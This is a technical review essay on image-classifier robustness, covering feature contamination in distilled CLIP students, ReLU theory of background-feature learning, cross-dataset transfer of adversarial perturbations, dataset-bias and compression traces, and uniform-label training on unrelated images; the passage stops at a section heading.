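The full experiment covered six pre-trained models and eight datasets, and some of the other results are harder to interpret. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, the student had an F1 score (which combines missed animals and false alarms) of 32.3 even under the training conditions, compared with the teacher's 49.3. The students on DomainNet, which mixes photographs and drawings, and the one vision transformer student on ImageNet also did much worse than their teachers on ordinary test images. These students had not learned to copy their teachers properly, so we can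 infer little about contamination from their failures on shifted data. On Camelyon17, which consists of tissue slides from different hospitals, the student copied its teacher well and the robustness gap was only 3 points.

### Could spurious correlations explain the gap?

The teacher's activations may well contain spurious features, but the student copies those activations, so Zhang and colleagues think spurious correlations should hurt both networks about equally.

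This argument assumes that a student that reproduces the teacher's activations computes them the same way. Suppose one activation measures how camel-shaped something is. The student could reproduce much of that activation on the training photographs by detecting sand, which would give it a spurious feature that the teacher lacks. This is less likely when the student has to match hundreds of activations instead of a single label, but it is still possible.

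Another possible explanation is that the teachers had already seen pictures like the test images. Zhang and colleagues dismiss this by citing a study in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed near-copies of the test images from its training data. But some of the same researchers later found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were drawings, paintings or other renditions (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They trained one CLIP network on 57 million natural images and another on a random sample of the same size from the web. On test sets cleaned of stray photographs, the network trained on natural images classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, compared with 39.6% for the other network.

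That probably explains much of the gap on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, since ImageNet contains very few renditions for a student to learn from. It doesn't explain the gap on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, which are made up of photographs. The network trained only on natural images was about as robust on such sets as the others. But the teachers had also seen far more varied photographs than the students, so the experiment cannot isolate contamination as the cause, and the case for contamination depends mainly on the theory.

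### The data model

Zhang and colleagues describe each image as a weighted sum of features:

x = Σ (core) y·z_j·m_j + Σ z_j·m_j.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each m_j is a direction in the space of possible images, at right angles to the others. The strengths z_j are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A core feature changes sign with the label, while a background feature has the same distribution in both classes. In the shifted test data, the core strengths have the same distribution as before, but every background strength lies between −1 and 0.

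These choices rule out the usual explanations for a network's failure, because the background does not help predict the label, the core features predict it perfectly, and a simple linear operation could separate the two.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Neuron k has a list of weights w_k, and its input is the sum of the image's numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. If the input is positive, the neuron "fires" and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. The network's score is the sum of these outputs, with roughly half added and the rest subtracted.

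### One neuron by hand

Early in training, nearly every image still contributes to the loss. If a neuron's output counts towards the positive class, each positive image on which it fires then adds a small multiple of itself to the neuron's weights, and each such negative image subtracts one. An image on which the neuron does not fire does not change the weights.

Suppose the neuron fires on all positive images and half of the negative ones, and that every feature has mean strength μ. We also assume that, within a class, no single feature has much influence on whether the neuron fires. The average updates are then proportional to the following amounts:

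| Neuron and feature | From positive images | From negative images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, background | μ/2 | −μ/4 | μ/4 |
| ReLU, core | μ/2 | +μ/4 | 3μ/4 |
| Linear, background | μ/2 | −μ/2 | 0 |
| Linear, core | μ/2 | +μ/2 | μ |

Negative images also strengthen the core feature, because it appears in them with a minus sign and the update subtracts them. The two classes' contributions to the background feature cancel in a linear neuron, which responds to every image. A ReLU neuron does not respond to half of the negative images, so only half of the correction occurs.

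Training makes this worse because the neuron fires on fewer negative images as its core weights grow. Once it fires on none, the core and background updates are both μ/2, so the neuron learns the sky behind a camel as fast as the camel itself. Cows stand under the same sky, but the neuron never fires on a cow, so cow images don't offset the growth of its background weights. By the same calculation, neurons that count towards the negative class also gain positive background weights.

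Learning a background feature can weaken the neuron's response to a camel. Suppose the trained neuron has a weight of 0.6 on one core feature and 0.4 on one background feature. In a typical camel picture, both features have a strength of 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. If the background feature disappears, the output drops to 0.30. If its strength becomes −0.5, the output drops to 0.10. At −0.8, the weighted sum is −0.02 and the neuron outputs zero, although the camel is as clear as before.

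### What the theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a whole network when the number of features, d₀, is large. They assume that the output signs stay fixed, that neurons have no bias term (an adjustable constant added to a neuron's input), that weight decay is weak, and that training draws fresh images at every step. The loss is the hinge loss, max(1 − y·score, 0). With high probability:

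- After enough steps, a constant fraction of the neurons fire on almost every image of one class and almost none of the other.
- In those neurons, the total weight on core features (with each feature's weight multiplied by its mean strength) reaches a constant size. So does the total on background features, up to logarithmic factors.
- The loss on new images from the training distribution approaches zero, while the loss on the shifted test data stays at a constant size, again up to logarithmic factors.
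- If linear neurons replace the ReLU neurons, each background weight stays at roughly its tiny random starting size.

Because training uses fresh images, the network is not memorising the backgrounds of particular pictures. Such memorisation is a separate way to learn features unrelated to the label. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) analyses it in simpler models and proves that it weakens as the model gets better at classifying new images. Feature contamination, by contrast, occurs even though the network in the theorem does very well on new images from the same source.

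The result for shifted data concerns loss, not accuracy. If the right class scores 0.5, the hinge loss is 0.5 but the answer is still right. Suppose the camel neuron above is paired with a mirror-image cow neuron, which has weights of −0.6 and 0.4. On a camel picture the camel neuron always receives the larger input, so a change of background can reduce the score to zero but never make it favour "cow". Real networks have many classes and lack this perfect symmetry, so a weakened response could easily lead to a wrong answer, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

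### Evidence from simulations and deep networks

The researchers simulated the model with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons. The ReLU network accumulated background weights, but the linear one did not. They also simulated distillation by training a network to output the strengths of the core features. The ReLU version still learned the background, and this result is the closest link between the theory and the CLIP experiment. Contamination also appeared with three other nonlinear functions in place of ReLU, in networks with bias terms and a more complicated relation between core features and label.

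The evidence from deep networks is more indirect. In trained ResNet-50 and vision transformer students, neurons responded strongly to a few classes and hardly at all to most others, as the theory requires. But all the blocks of the transformer and the later blocks of the ResNet already had this asymmetry before training, so learning cannot have produced it there. It could still cause contamination, since the calculation depends only on neurons firing unequally on different classes. On shifted images, the students' neurons became less selective, and heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction gave less weight to the object. The heatmaps looked similar when only the style of a picture changed.

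Contamination would produce these results, but so would other failures. The CIFAR-10 pictures with red padding are better evidence that a deep network learns colours unrelated to the label. However, the researchers only compared visualisations of the learned features and did not measure how much those features reduced accuracy.

### How far does the theory carry?

Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, proved that training shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs in linear networks, and in ReLU networks with weight decay. Most of the apparent conflict with the result above comes from their definition of "irrelevant", which roughly requires that an input average to zero whatever the relevant inputs are. Zhang and colleagues' background strengths are all positive, so they don't meet this definition.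 Beneventano and colleagues also note that weights on unbalanced inputs can grow in a ReLU network.

This matches the hand calculation, in which the update for the background feature is zero when μ = 0. This kind of contamination therefore depends on background features having a non-zero average. Developers usually subtract the average colour from training images, which should weaken the effect in the first layer. The subtraction should matter less in deeper layers, because the outputs of ReLU neurons are never negative and so nearly always have a positive average.

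The strength of weight decay also matters. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) proves that two-layer networks can discard irrelevant directions, but its proof generally needs strong decay. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) predicts that a trained network's internal representations will not vary at all with irrelevant features if the representations satisfy a certain alignment condition. Zhang and colleagues' theorems cover a limited number of training steps, so they leave open whether much longer training would remove the contamination.

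The assumed shift is the least realistic part of the model. It moves every background feature in the same direction, to a range that never occurred in training. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reviews proofs that ReLU networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data, whatever the true pattern there. Some of the failure in the theorem therefore comes from extrapolation, although extrapolating would do little harm if the background weights were close to zero. When a camel moves from a desert to a motorway, it seems more natural for new background features to replace the old ones. In the worked example, losing the background reduced the neuron's response by only 40%. Contamination probably makes networks less reliable under ordinary changes of background, but by less than the theorem suggests.

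### Does pre-training help?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on very diverse images makes background features easier to separate from the core ones, rather than removing them. They tested this on PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A linear classifier using the activations of a CLIP ResNet-50 misidentified the style of 0.19% of the pictures, compared with 1.02% for a ResNet-50 trained on PACS without its sketches. The CLIP network was also better at recognising the objects in sketches, with 85.7% accuracy against 76.5%. Information about style was more accessible in the more robust network, so a network can evidently represent a background feature without relying on it much.

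Newer distillation results are consistent with the conjecture but do not settle it. *CLIP-RD* (2026) improved the method of copying but gained only 1.1 to 2.0 points on shifted versions of ImageNet. The student's initial weights seem to matter more. In *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025), a vision transformer already pre-trained as a CLIP network learned from a larger one and scored 70.9% on ImageNet-R. Zhang and colleagues' student, which had the same design but started from random weights, scored 44.4%. The training methods also differed, but hardly enough to explain the 26-point gap. Pre-training may have separated the features, or it may only have included more drawings.

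For networks without such pre-training, Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting the weight updates to directions that contain only core features, but nobody knows how to find those directions in general. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a more practical approach in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. During training, they extract background features from the in-distribution images and use them as stand-ins for the features of OOD images, which often have similar backgrounds. They then train the network to shrink these features, which made networks less overconfident on OOD images.

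## Why do unrelated image datasets share undesirable features?

Lee and colleagues claim that even house numbers and cartoon characters share features with pictures of animals and vehicles. This is trivially true in the sense that every feature has a value for every image, but a feature matters for training only if its value varies enough on the unrelated images to affect the network's answers. In the toy model with 10,000 faint numbers, the numbers average about +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. For an unrelated picture that contains only the random noise, the average is typically about 0.01 away from zero. That is a third of the usual signal, so a classifier that relies on the average will lean slightly towards one class, although the picture shows neither.

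Researchers have proposed that the features real networks respond to in this way could be regularities in the images, by-products of the training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve), or traces left by cameras and image-processing software.

### Perturbations learned from paintings and X-rays

If an alteration that misleads one network also misleads a network trained on different images, the two probably rely on some of the same features. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator, a network that slightly alters pictures, on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays. They then applied it to ImageNet photographs. The fooling rate is the share of photographs for which the alteration changed a classifier's answer.

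The generators could change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The one trained on paintings fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, on 99.6% of the photographs, and the one trained on comics fooled it on 99.8%. But both generators were trained to fool VGG-16 itself, and only their training images came from a different dataset.

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the most harmful alteration pushes each pixel against the sign of its weight. This alteration doesn't depend on the picture, so someone could find it using paintings, X-rays or television static. Deep networks are not linear, but a generator trained on ImageNet photographs did no better against VGG-16 than the one trained on comics. The 99% figure is therefore much stronger evidence about VGG-16 than about paintings.

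Naseer and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they trained the generators against CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. These are the fooling rates on three ImageNet classifiers, with the same limit on each pixel:

| Source of the alteration | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
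| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |

The generators trained on paintings and comics fooled the classifiers roughly 1.7 to 2 times as often as noise did. When the pictures were X-rays and the network had also been trained on X-rays, the fooling rate was 17 points above noise on VGG-19 but only 3 to 4 points above it on the other two classifiers. ResNet-50 still classified 67.7% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 70.7% under noise. The highest fooling rate in these tests was 88%, on VGG-19, but it required changes of up to 32 per pixel, and noise of that size fooled VGG-19 61% of the time. The developers of CheXNet, the X-ray network, started from weights trained on ImageNet, so even the remaining effect may not come from X-rays.

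The generator did better against the same X-ray network when trained on paintings than when trained on X-rays. Paintings may have more features in common with photographs, or the generator may have learned more from 80,000 varied pictures than from 10,000 similar ones.

An earlier paper, *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017), tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead a network when added to most pictures. It applied patterns made for ImageNet networks to networks of the same design trained on Places-205, another set of ordinary photographs, covering 205 kinds of scene. Patterns computed from ImageNet photographs lost 19 to 30 percentage points of their fooling rate, while patterns computed from the ImageNet network without any photographs lost 4 to 19.

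Mopuri and Garg conclude that a pattern computed from one dataset depends heavily on that dataset. However, such patterns also had higher fooling rates to begin with. On VGG-16, Naseer and colleagues list a fooling rate of 78.3% for the pattern computed from photographs, so a loss of 18.9 points would leave about 59%, or three quarters of its original effect. The pattern computed without photographs started at 47.1% and would keep about 43%. Without a figure for random noise on the Places networks, we can't tell how much of the photograph-based pattern's remaining effect reflects shared features, but it looks like more than the X-ray network shared with ImageNet classifiers.

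Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred methods for misleading one network with alterations computed on another. They regard transfer between domains, such as paintings and photographs, as the hardest case, but they also treat the 2019 results as validation of a "shared adversarial space", which seems too strong given the X-ray results. Their own benchmark covers only ImageNet classifiers, and its results suggest that networks can learn different weaknesses even from the same photographs. With changes limited to 16 per pixel, the method of Naseer and colleagues caused four convolutional networks to misclassify 96–99% of the images, but a standard vision transformer misclassified only 38%. An adversarially trained network misclassified 42%, compared with 40% under the simplest attack in the benchmark.

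### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features are real patterns in the images. On this view, two networks share a weakness because both have learned the same faint but useful pattern. To test whether such patterns are enough to classify pictures, they built a training set in which the visible content does not match the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
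2. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new class for it, such as "cat". One version of the experiment chooses the class at random. The other follows a fixed rule, so that every dog gets the same new class.
3. Alter the picture slightly until the network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
4. Label the altered picture "cat", and repeat the process for the whole training set.
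5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the network trained on it still learned to classify ordinary pictures. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
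|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new classes by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result, 43.7%, is lower than the random version's but more convincing. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call every dog a cat and score zero, so the accuracy must come from the faint patterns, which the network learned despite strong visible evidence for another answer. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version, step 3 makes the visible features agree slightly with the new labels, which accounts for a little of the accuracy, but under the fixed rule the visible features still point to the wrong class.

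Ilyas and colleagues then trained networks of five designs on fixed-rule pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial pictures most often misled the designs that had learned most from the fixed-rule pictures. We would expect this if shared patterns cause shared weaknesses. But this explanation doesn't hold for every perturbation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between networks, and a network could not learn to classify from them.

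Each of these experiments used a single dataset. They show that CIFAR-10 pictures contain faint patterns that predict CIFAR-10 classes, but not that house numbers contain the same patterns. Repeating the procedure with house numbers would not show whether they already contain the patterns, because step 3 would add them. This explanation covers unrelated datasets only if the patterns occur in many kinds of picture and happen to predict a class in one of them. They might be particular combinations of edges and fine texture. Accuracy gains from training on unrelated images would be indirect evidence that such shared patterns exist.

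### Does the training objective decide which features matter?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that the relabelling experiment considers only supervised learning, in which networks learn from class labels. They argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, and tested three kinds of learner that do not need labels. A contrastive learner is trained to produce similar activations for two altered versions of the same picture, a masked-image learner to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and a diffusion learner to remove noise from a picture.

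The test used another construction from Ilyas and colleagues. It alters one training picture until a network's penultimate activations match those for a second picture, then gives it the second picture's label. With an ordinary network, the result still looks mostly like the first picture and only its non-robust features match the label, whereas an adversarially trained network makes the robust features match.

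Li and colleagues trained each kind of learner on these pictures, added a linear classifier, and measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They divided that accuracy by what the same kind of learner achieved after training on the original pictures. The lowest ratio among the four kinds, including supervised learning, was the feature's cross-paradigm relative usefulness. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. If a learner scored 80% after training on the original pictures, a ratio of 0.307 would mean about 25%. The results from the original supervised experiment give almost equal ratios, 0.854 and 0.823. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the cross-paradigm figures were 0.672 and 0.134.

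Adversarial pictures also transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network of the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a type of training, and that the type of training affects transfer much more than network design. The second conclusion may not extend to newer designs, because their three supervised networks were all convolutional. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, vision transformers shared far fewer weaknesses with convolutional networks.

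The low usefulness scores show that contrastive learners make little use of the patterns, but the patterns could still be present in the images. Suppose a constructed picture looks like a frog but has the label "ship", and contains only a faint pattern typical of ships. Training a supervised network on the labels encourages it to use the pattern, because the pattern predicts the label. A contrastive learner is trained without labels and will mostly encode the frog. Contrastive training also crops pictures and changes their colours, which probably damages faint patterns.

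The results count against a simple version of the data explanation, in which the patterns are so basic that any network would learn them. Li and colleagues also questioned the related claim that ordinary training on pictures with only robust features produces a robust network. In a supervised test with a stronger attack and a limit of 4/255, a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of only 12.4%. A contrastive learner trained on robust features had almost no robust accuracy. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the images.

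The training objective can't fully explain why unrelated datasets share undesirable features. The paintings generator and the X-ray generator were trained against the same X-ray network with the same objective, but one transferred to ImageNet classifiers better than the other.

### Cameras, compression and resizing

Paintings, comics and bird photographs have little subject matter in common, but most of those that people download for training are JPEG files, and many have been resized with similar software. Networks trained on them might learn the same features because the images were processed in similar ways.

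Researchers have long suspected that such traces help classifiers. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms (2024)* describes a 2015 study in which Model and Shamir cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each picture in several object-recognition datasets and used the patches to detect and compare bias. If a program can name an object from such a patch, it must be using something like traces of the lighting or the camera.

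Stojnić and colleagues investigated how such traces become useful to a network. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings, so several classes shared each combination. They then recompressed the photographs, varying the probability that a picture received its class's settings instead of random ones. As this probability rose, ResNet-50 networks encoded the settings more strongly and relied on them more. When it was high, their accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set.

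Although the experiment manipulated only compression, the networks also became better at identifying how a picture had been resized, which company made the camera, and which aperture the photographer used. They had apparently learned to detect low-level traces in general, which could help explain why unrelated datasets share undesirable features. A network might become sensitive to traces because they predict a class in one dataset, and then respond to different traces in another.

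Associations between topic and camera settings also occur naturally. Stojnić and colleagues found that, among 40 million captioned web images with camera data, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They trained networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images, in which the strength of the association was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network trained on the strongest association was the worst at recognising objects, and camera traces interfered most with its recognition.

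A network trained on ImageNet images recompressed with random settings identified JPEG settings with accuracy close to chance, and lower than that of a network trained on the original images. Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence that the weak association between class and JPEG settings in ImageNet makes networks sensitive to those settings. But random recompression also trains the network on each class under many different settings, which could itself reduce its sensitivity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the association.

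Stojnić and colleagues' experiment with artificial pictures is harder to explain by processing alone. They trained networks on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed with the same high-quality settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to reproduce the traces in its own training images. Alternatively, the networks may have learned to use fine detail because it helps them recognise objects. This would make them sensitive to anything that changes fine detail, including compression, even if the training pictures contained no camera or processing traces.

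The study does not test whether adversarial perturbations act on these traces, or whether a network trained to ignore them in one dataset also ignores them in another. Processing traces are a likely source of some shared features, but these experiments do not show what fraction they account for.

### Can datasets share features and still be easy to tell apart?

Image datasets have much in common, but it is still possible to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that this was easy with the datasets of that time. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger and more varied collections. They trained a network on a million images from each of three datasets: YFCC, which comes from the photo site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. The network correctly identified the source of new images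 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

As a control, Liu and He drew several random samples from a single dataset and treated them as separate datasets. Networks could only memorise which picture belonged to which sample, so their success with real datasets must come from actual differences between the datasets. Liu and He also tested all 20 combinations of three datasets from a set of six. Accuracy was above 80% except in the four combinations that contained both DataComp and LAION. Those two draw on the same web archive, Common Crawl, so sharing a source seems to make datasets much more alike.

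Liu and He found that features learned by networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from also helped with ordinary image classification, so some of those features reflect what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the main clue to a picture's dataset is its original size, which leaves traces after resizing. They showed trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size common in CC, the networks assigned 49–57% to CC.

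Saleknia and Sabokrou then shrank all the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again, to make the resizing traces more uniform. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. In another test, they shrank each picture, restored it to its original size and subtracted the original. Networks trained on the differences alone scored 88–89%. The differences contain fine detail from the original scene as well as traces of resizing, so this test does not separate the two very well.

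Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the pictures by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time, close to the 45% that human experts had scored in the earlier study. They conclude that the datasets have very similar content. But grouping finds the largest differences between pictures, such as those between people and landscapes, so it may miss subtler differences between the datasets. A linear classifier using the same DINOv2 features identified the dataset correctly 67% of the time. Traces of resizing clearly explain much of the original result, but differences in content probably explain some of it too.

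Datasets can have marks of this kind and still share features. Suppose a blur feature averages 0 in one dataset and 2 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A threshold at 1 identifies the dataset correctly 84% of the time, but the feature varies just as much within either dataset, and many of the values overlap. To tell datasets apart, a network needs features that it can compute on all of them.

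The marks could still cause problems for training on unrelated images. Just as a network might learn to ignore beige only when there is a bed in the picture, it might learn to ignore an undesirable feature only in pictures with the marks of the unrelated dataset. A network with 7,000 parameters can recognise fairly well which dataset an image comes from, so a large network could easily learn to do this.

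Some undesirable features may also be specific to one dataset. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, looked for dataset fingerprints in networks trained on text. They recorded how strongly each network associated different keywords with each class, then compared the record of a network trained on several datasets with that of a network trained on all but one of them. The difference matched the record of a network trained on the missing dataset alone, and in this controlled test the method distinguished matching from non-matching datasets perfectly. A network trained on a mixture had therefore kept associations specific to each dataset in it. The experiments involved no images, but if image classifiers behave similarly, unrelated images could not help remove every undesirable feature.

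### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about how well perturbations should transfer between two networks when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Change | Features come from the images | Features come from the objective | Features come from processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, different objective | Transfer mostly survives | Transfer falls | Transfer survives if both networks encode the traces |
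| Same objective, very different images | Transfer falls as the images become less alike | Transfer survives | Transfer depends on whether the cameras and software are similar |
| Same images and objective, but random compression and resizing for every picture | Transfer mostly survives | Transfer survives | Transfer falls |

Transfer fell when Li and colleagues changed the objective, which supports the objective explanation. But transfer also varied with the images. Perturbations kept much of their effect between ImageNet and Places. Those made using chest X-rays and a network trained on chest X-rays were clearly more effective than noise on VGG-19, but only slightly more effective on the other two ImageNet classifiers. The objective alone would not predict this weaker transfer from X-rays. Either the images or their processing could explain it, because X-rays differ from web photographs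 in subject, texture and equipment.

These results make sense if the patterns come from the images and the training objective determines which ones a network uses. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that the patterns exist, at least within a dataset. If this explanation is right, two sets of web photographs should share many undesirable features, more than photographs share with X-rays.

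There is only indirect evidence for the last row of the table, which bears on whether processing supplies many of these patterns. Stojnić and colleagues found that random compression made a network encode JPEG settings less, and Saleknia and Sabokrou found that more uniform resizing made datasets harder to tell apart, but neither group measured how well perturbations transferred afterwards. A direct test would train separate networks from scratch on two unrelated datasets, once with the original files and once with random compression and resizing, and compare the transfer between them. If transfer fell sharply in the second case, many of the shared features would come from the image files rather than the scenes they show.

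## How can unrelated images teach a network to ignore a feature?

If a network gives a photo of a beige bedroom a 90% probability of showing a camel, training that lowers this probability has to weaken the network's response to something in the bedroom, such as the carpet. This may also weaken its response to beige sand.

OAT, the method of Lee and colleagues, lowers such scores by means of the uniform label. With two classes, the "right" answer for the bedroom is 50% camel and 50% cow, and with c classes each gets 1/c. Nobody has to look at the image to label it. The loss is the cross-entropy

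−(1/c) · Σ log p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. It reaches its minimum, log c, when all the probabilities are equal. With ten classes the minimum is 2.30, and a network that gives one class 91% and the others 1% each has a loss of 4.15. Training pushes each class's score down in proportion to p_k − 1/c. In this example, it lowers the favourite's score with a strength of 0.81 and raises each of the others with a strength of 0.09.

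Random labels would have the same effect on average, but with more noise. Labelling each image with the network's top prediction would instead strengthen its response to the carpet.

Making the network neutral about bedrooms is meant to improve how it classifies camels and cows. The theoretical argument that this works assumes a simple model of the features.

### The Gaussian model

The model adapts the earlier example of many faint numbers from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The numbers are now the outputs of a feature extractor instead of parts of the image. One feature, z_1, is robust, and the other d features are non-robust. N(m, s²) stands for a random number with mean m and standard deviation s.

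| Feature | Target images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Robust: z_1 | N(y, u²) | N(0, v²), with v small |
| Non-robust: z_2 to z_(d+1) | N(ηy, 1) | N(ηq, 1) |

The label y is +1 for camel and −1 for cow. Each OOD image has an unobserved q, also +1 or −1, for the class its non-robust features point towards, and the constant η measures how strongly they point towards it. A bedroom image contains no camel shape, so its z_1 stays near zero, but its non-robust features have the same distribution as those of a real target image.

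The model is therefore based on the assumption that the datasets share non-robust features. Lee and colleagues list this assumption in their conference slides. The theorems show what would follow from it, but they are not evidence for it.

The classifier gives "camel" the probability σ(w·z), where w·z is the weighted sum of the features and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the sigmoid function. Its starting weights are

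w = [0, 1/d, …, 1/d],

so it averages the non-robust features and ignores the robust one. Tsipras and colleagues explain why ordinary training would produce something like this. The average of the faint numbers is almost always right, whereas the robust feature might agree with the label only 95% of the time. They proved that ordinary training of a linear classifier can give over 99% accuracy on unaltered data and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the accuracy of the robust feature alone in both cases.

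Giving the robust feature a weight of exactly zero is a simplification. With u = 0.5, η = 0.03 and 10,000 non-robust features, the statistically best classifier would take about 31% of its average score from the robust feature. With η = 1, the share would be well under 1%. Lee and colleagues argue that η can be large here because tiny changes to an image can greatly change a network's features.

### Three theorems about adversarial training

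The first three theorems describe adversarial training on the OOD images alone, with the target value t = 0.5 (the uniform label for two classes) and a fixed feature extractor.

*Theorem 1* concerns the attack. The adversary can shift each feature by up to λ, and the most harmful direction for feature z_k is the sign of

w_k · (σ(w·z) − ½).

The classifier's output nearly always has the same sign as q, so the attack moves the average non-robust feature from ηq to (η + λ)q. A bedroom image that leaned towards "camel" now leans further. The classifier gives the robust feature no weight, so changing it would not affect the loss, and the attack leaves it unchanged.

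*Theorem 2* gives the resulting gradients. Write z̄ for the altered features. The gradient for weight w_k is the average of

z̄_k · (σ(w·z̄) − ½).

Lee and colleagues then replace σ(w·z̄) with 1 or 0, as if the classifier were certain about every altered image. This makes the gradient about ½(η + λ) for each non-robust weight and zero for the robust weight. Gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, so the non-robust weights shrink while the robust weight stays the same.

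Theorem 3 covers a classifier that already gives the robust feature some positive weight. Here the attack also shifts this feature, whose weight has a gradient of about ½λ. Both kinds of weight shrink, but the non-robust ones shrink faster because their gradient, ½(η + λ), is larger.

The approximation in Theorem 2 is rough. With η = 1 and λ = 0.5, it gives a gradient of 0.75. But if there are many features, each with weight 1/d, the output before the sigmoid is only about 1.5 in size. The classifier is then 82% sure, not 100%, and the gradient is 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.48. The gap grows as the weights shrink:

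| Each non-robust weight | Output before the sigmoid | Probability of the favoured class | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/d | 7.5 | over 99.9% | 0.75 |
| 1/d | 1.5 | 82% | 0.48 |
| 0.5/d | 0.75 | 68% | 0.27 |
| 0.1/d | 0.15 | 54% | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The gradient always has the right sign, so the weights move towards zero. A constant gradient of 0.75 would push them past zero, but the true gradient shrinks as they approach it, so they settle there if the steps are small enough. Because the gradient shrinks, the uniform label has little effect on small weights. If a non-robust feature helps even slightly on the target images, training on both kinds of data may therefore leave it with some weight.

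Theorem 3 has a similar limitation. Lee and colleagues write that the non-robust gradients are always larger, but their derivation assumes that the non-robust features decide the output. Suppose training has nearly eliminated the non-robust weights and the robust weight is 2, with v = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 as before. The gradient is then about 0.15 for the robust weight and 0.13 for a non-robust weight just above zero. From then on, only the target images prevent the robust weight from shrinking too.

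### The version for ordinary training

Their argument for training without attacks uses one desirable feature, z_1, and one undesirable feature, z_2. On OOD images, z_1 follows N(0, σ_1²) and z_2 follows N(κq, σ_2²), where κ takes the place of η and σ_1 is much smaller than σ_2. The classifier again hardly depends on z_1, perhaps because it had too few training images.

According to Theorem 4, OOD images barely change w_1, the desirable feature's weight. Since w_1 is small, the proof drops w_1·z_1 from the output. The gradient for w_1 then becomes the average of σ(w_2·z_2) − t multiplied by the average of z_1, and it is zero because the average of z_1 is zero. This holds for any target t, so t can be whatever best removes the undesirable feature.

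*Theorem 5* shows that t = 0.5 does this. The gradient for w_2 is approximately the average of

z_2 · (σ(w_2·z_2) − ½).

This is positive when w_2 is positive and negative when w_2 is negative, so training moves w_2 towards zero from either side.

For a positive w_2, the inequality behind this holds for every non-zero z_2, not just "with high probability" as stated in the proof. σ(w_2·z_2) − ½ has the same sign as z_2, so their product is never negative, whatever the values of q and κ. This step doesn't require the feature to be undesirable, so the uniform label also shrinks the weight of any other independent feature that varies on the OOD images, including one that detects camels.

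### Where the selectivity comes from

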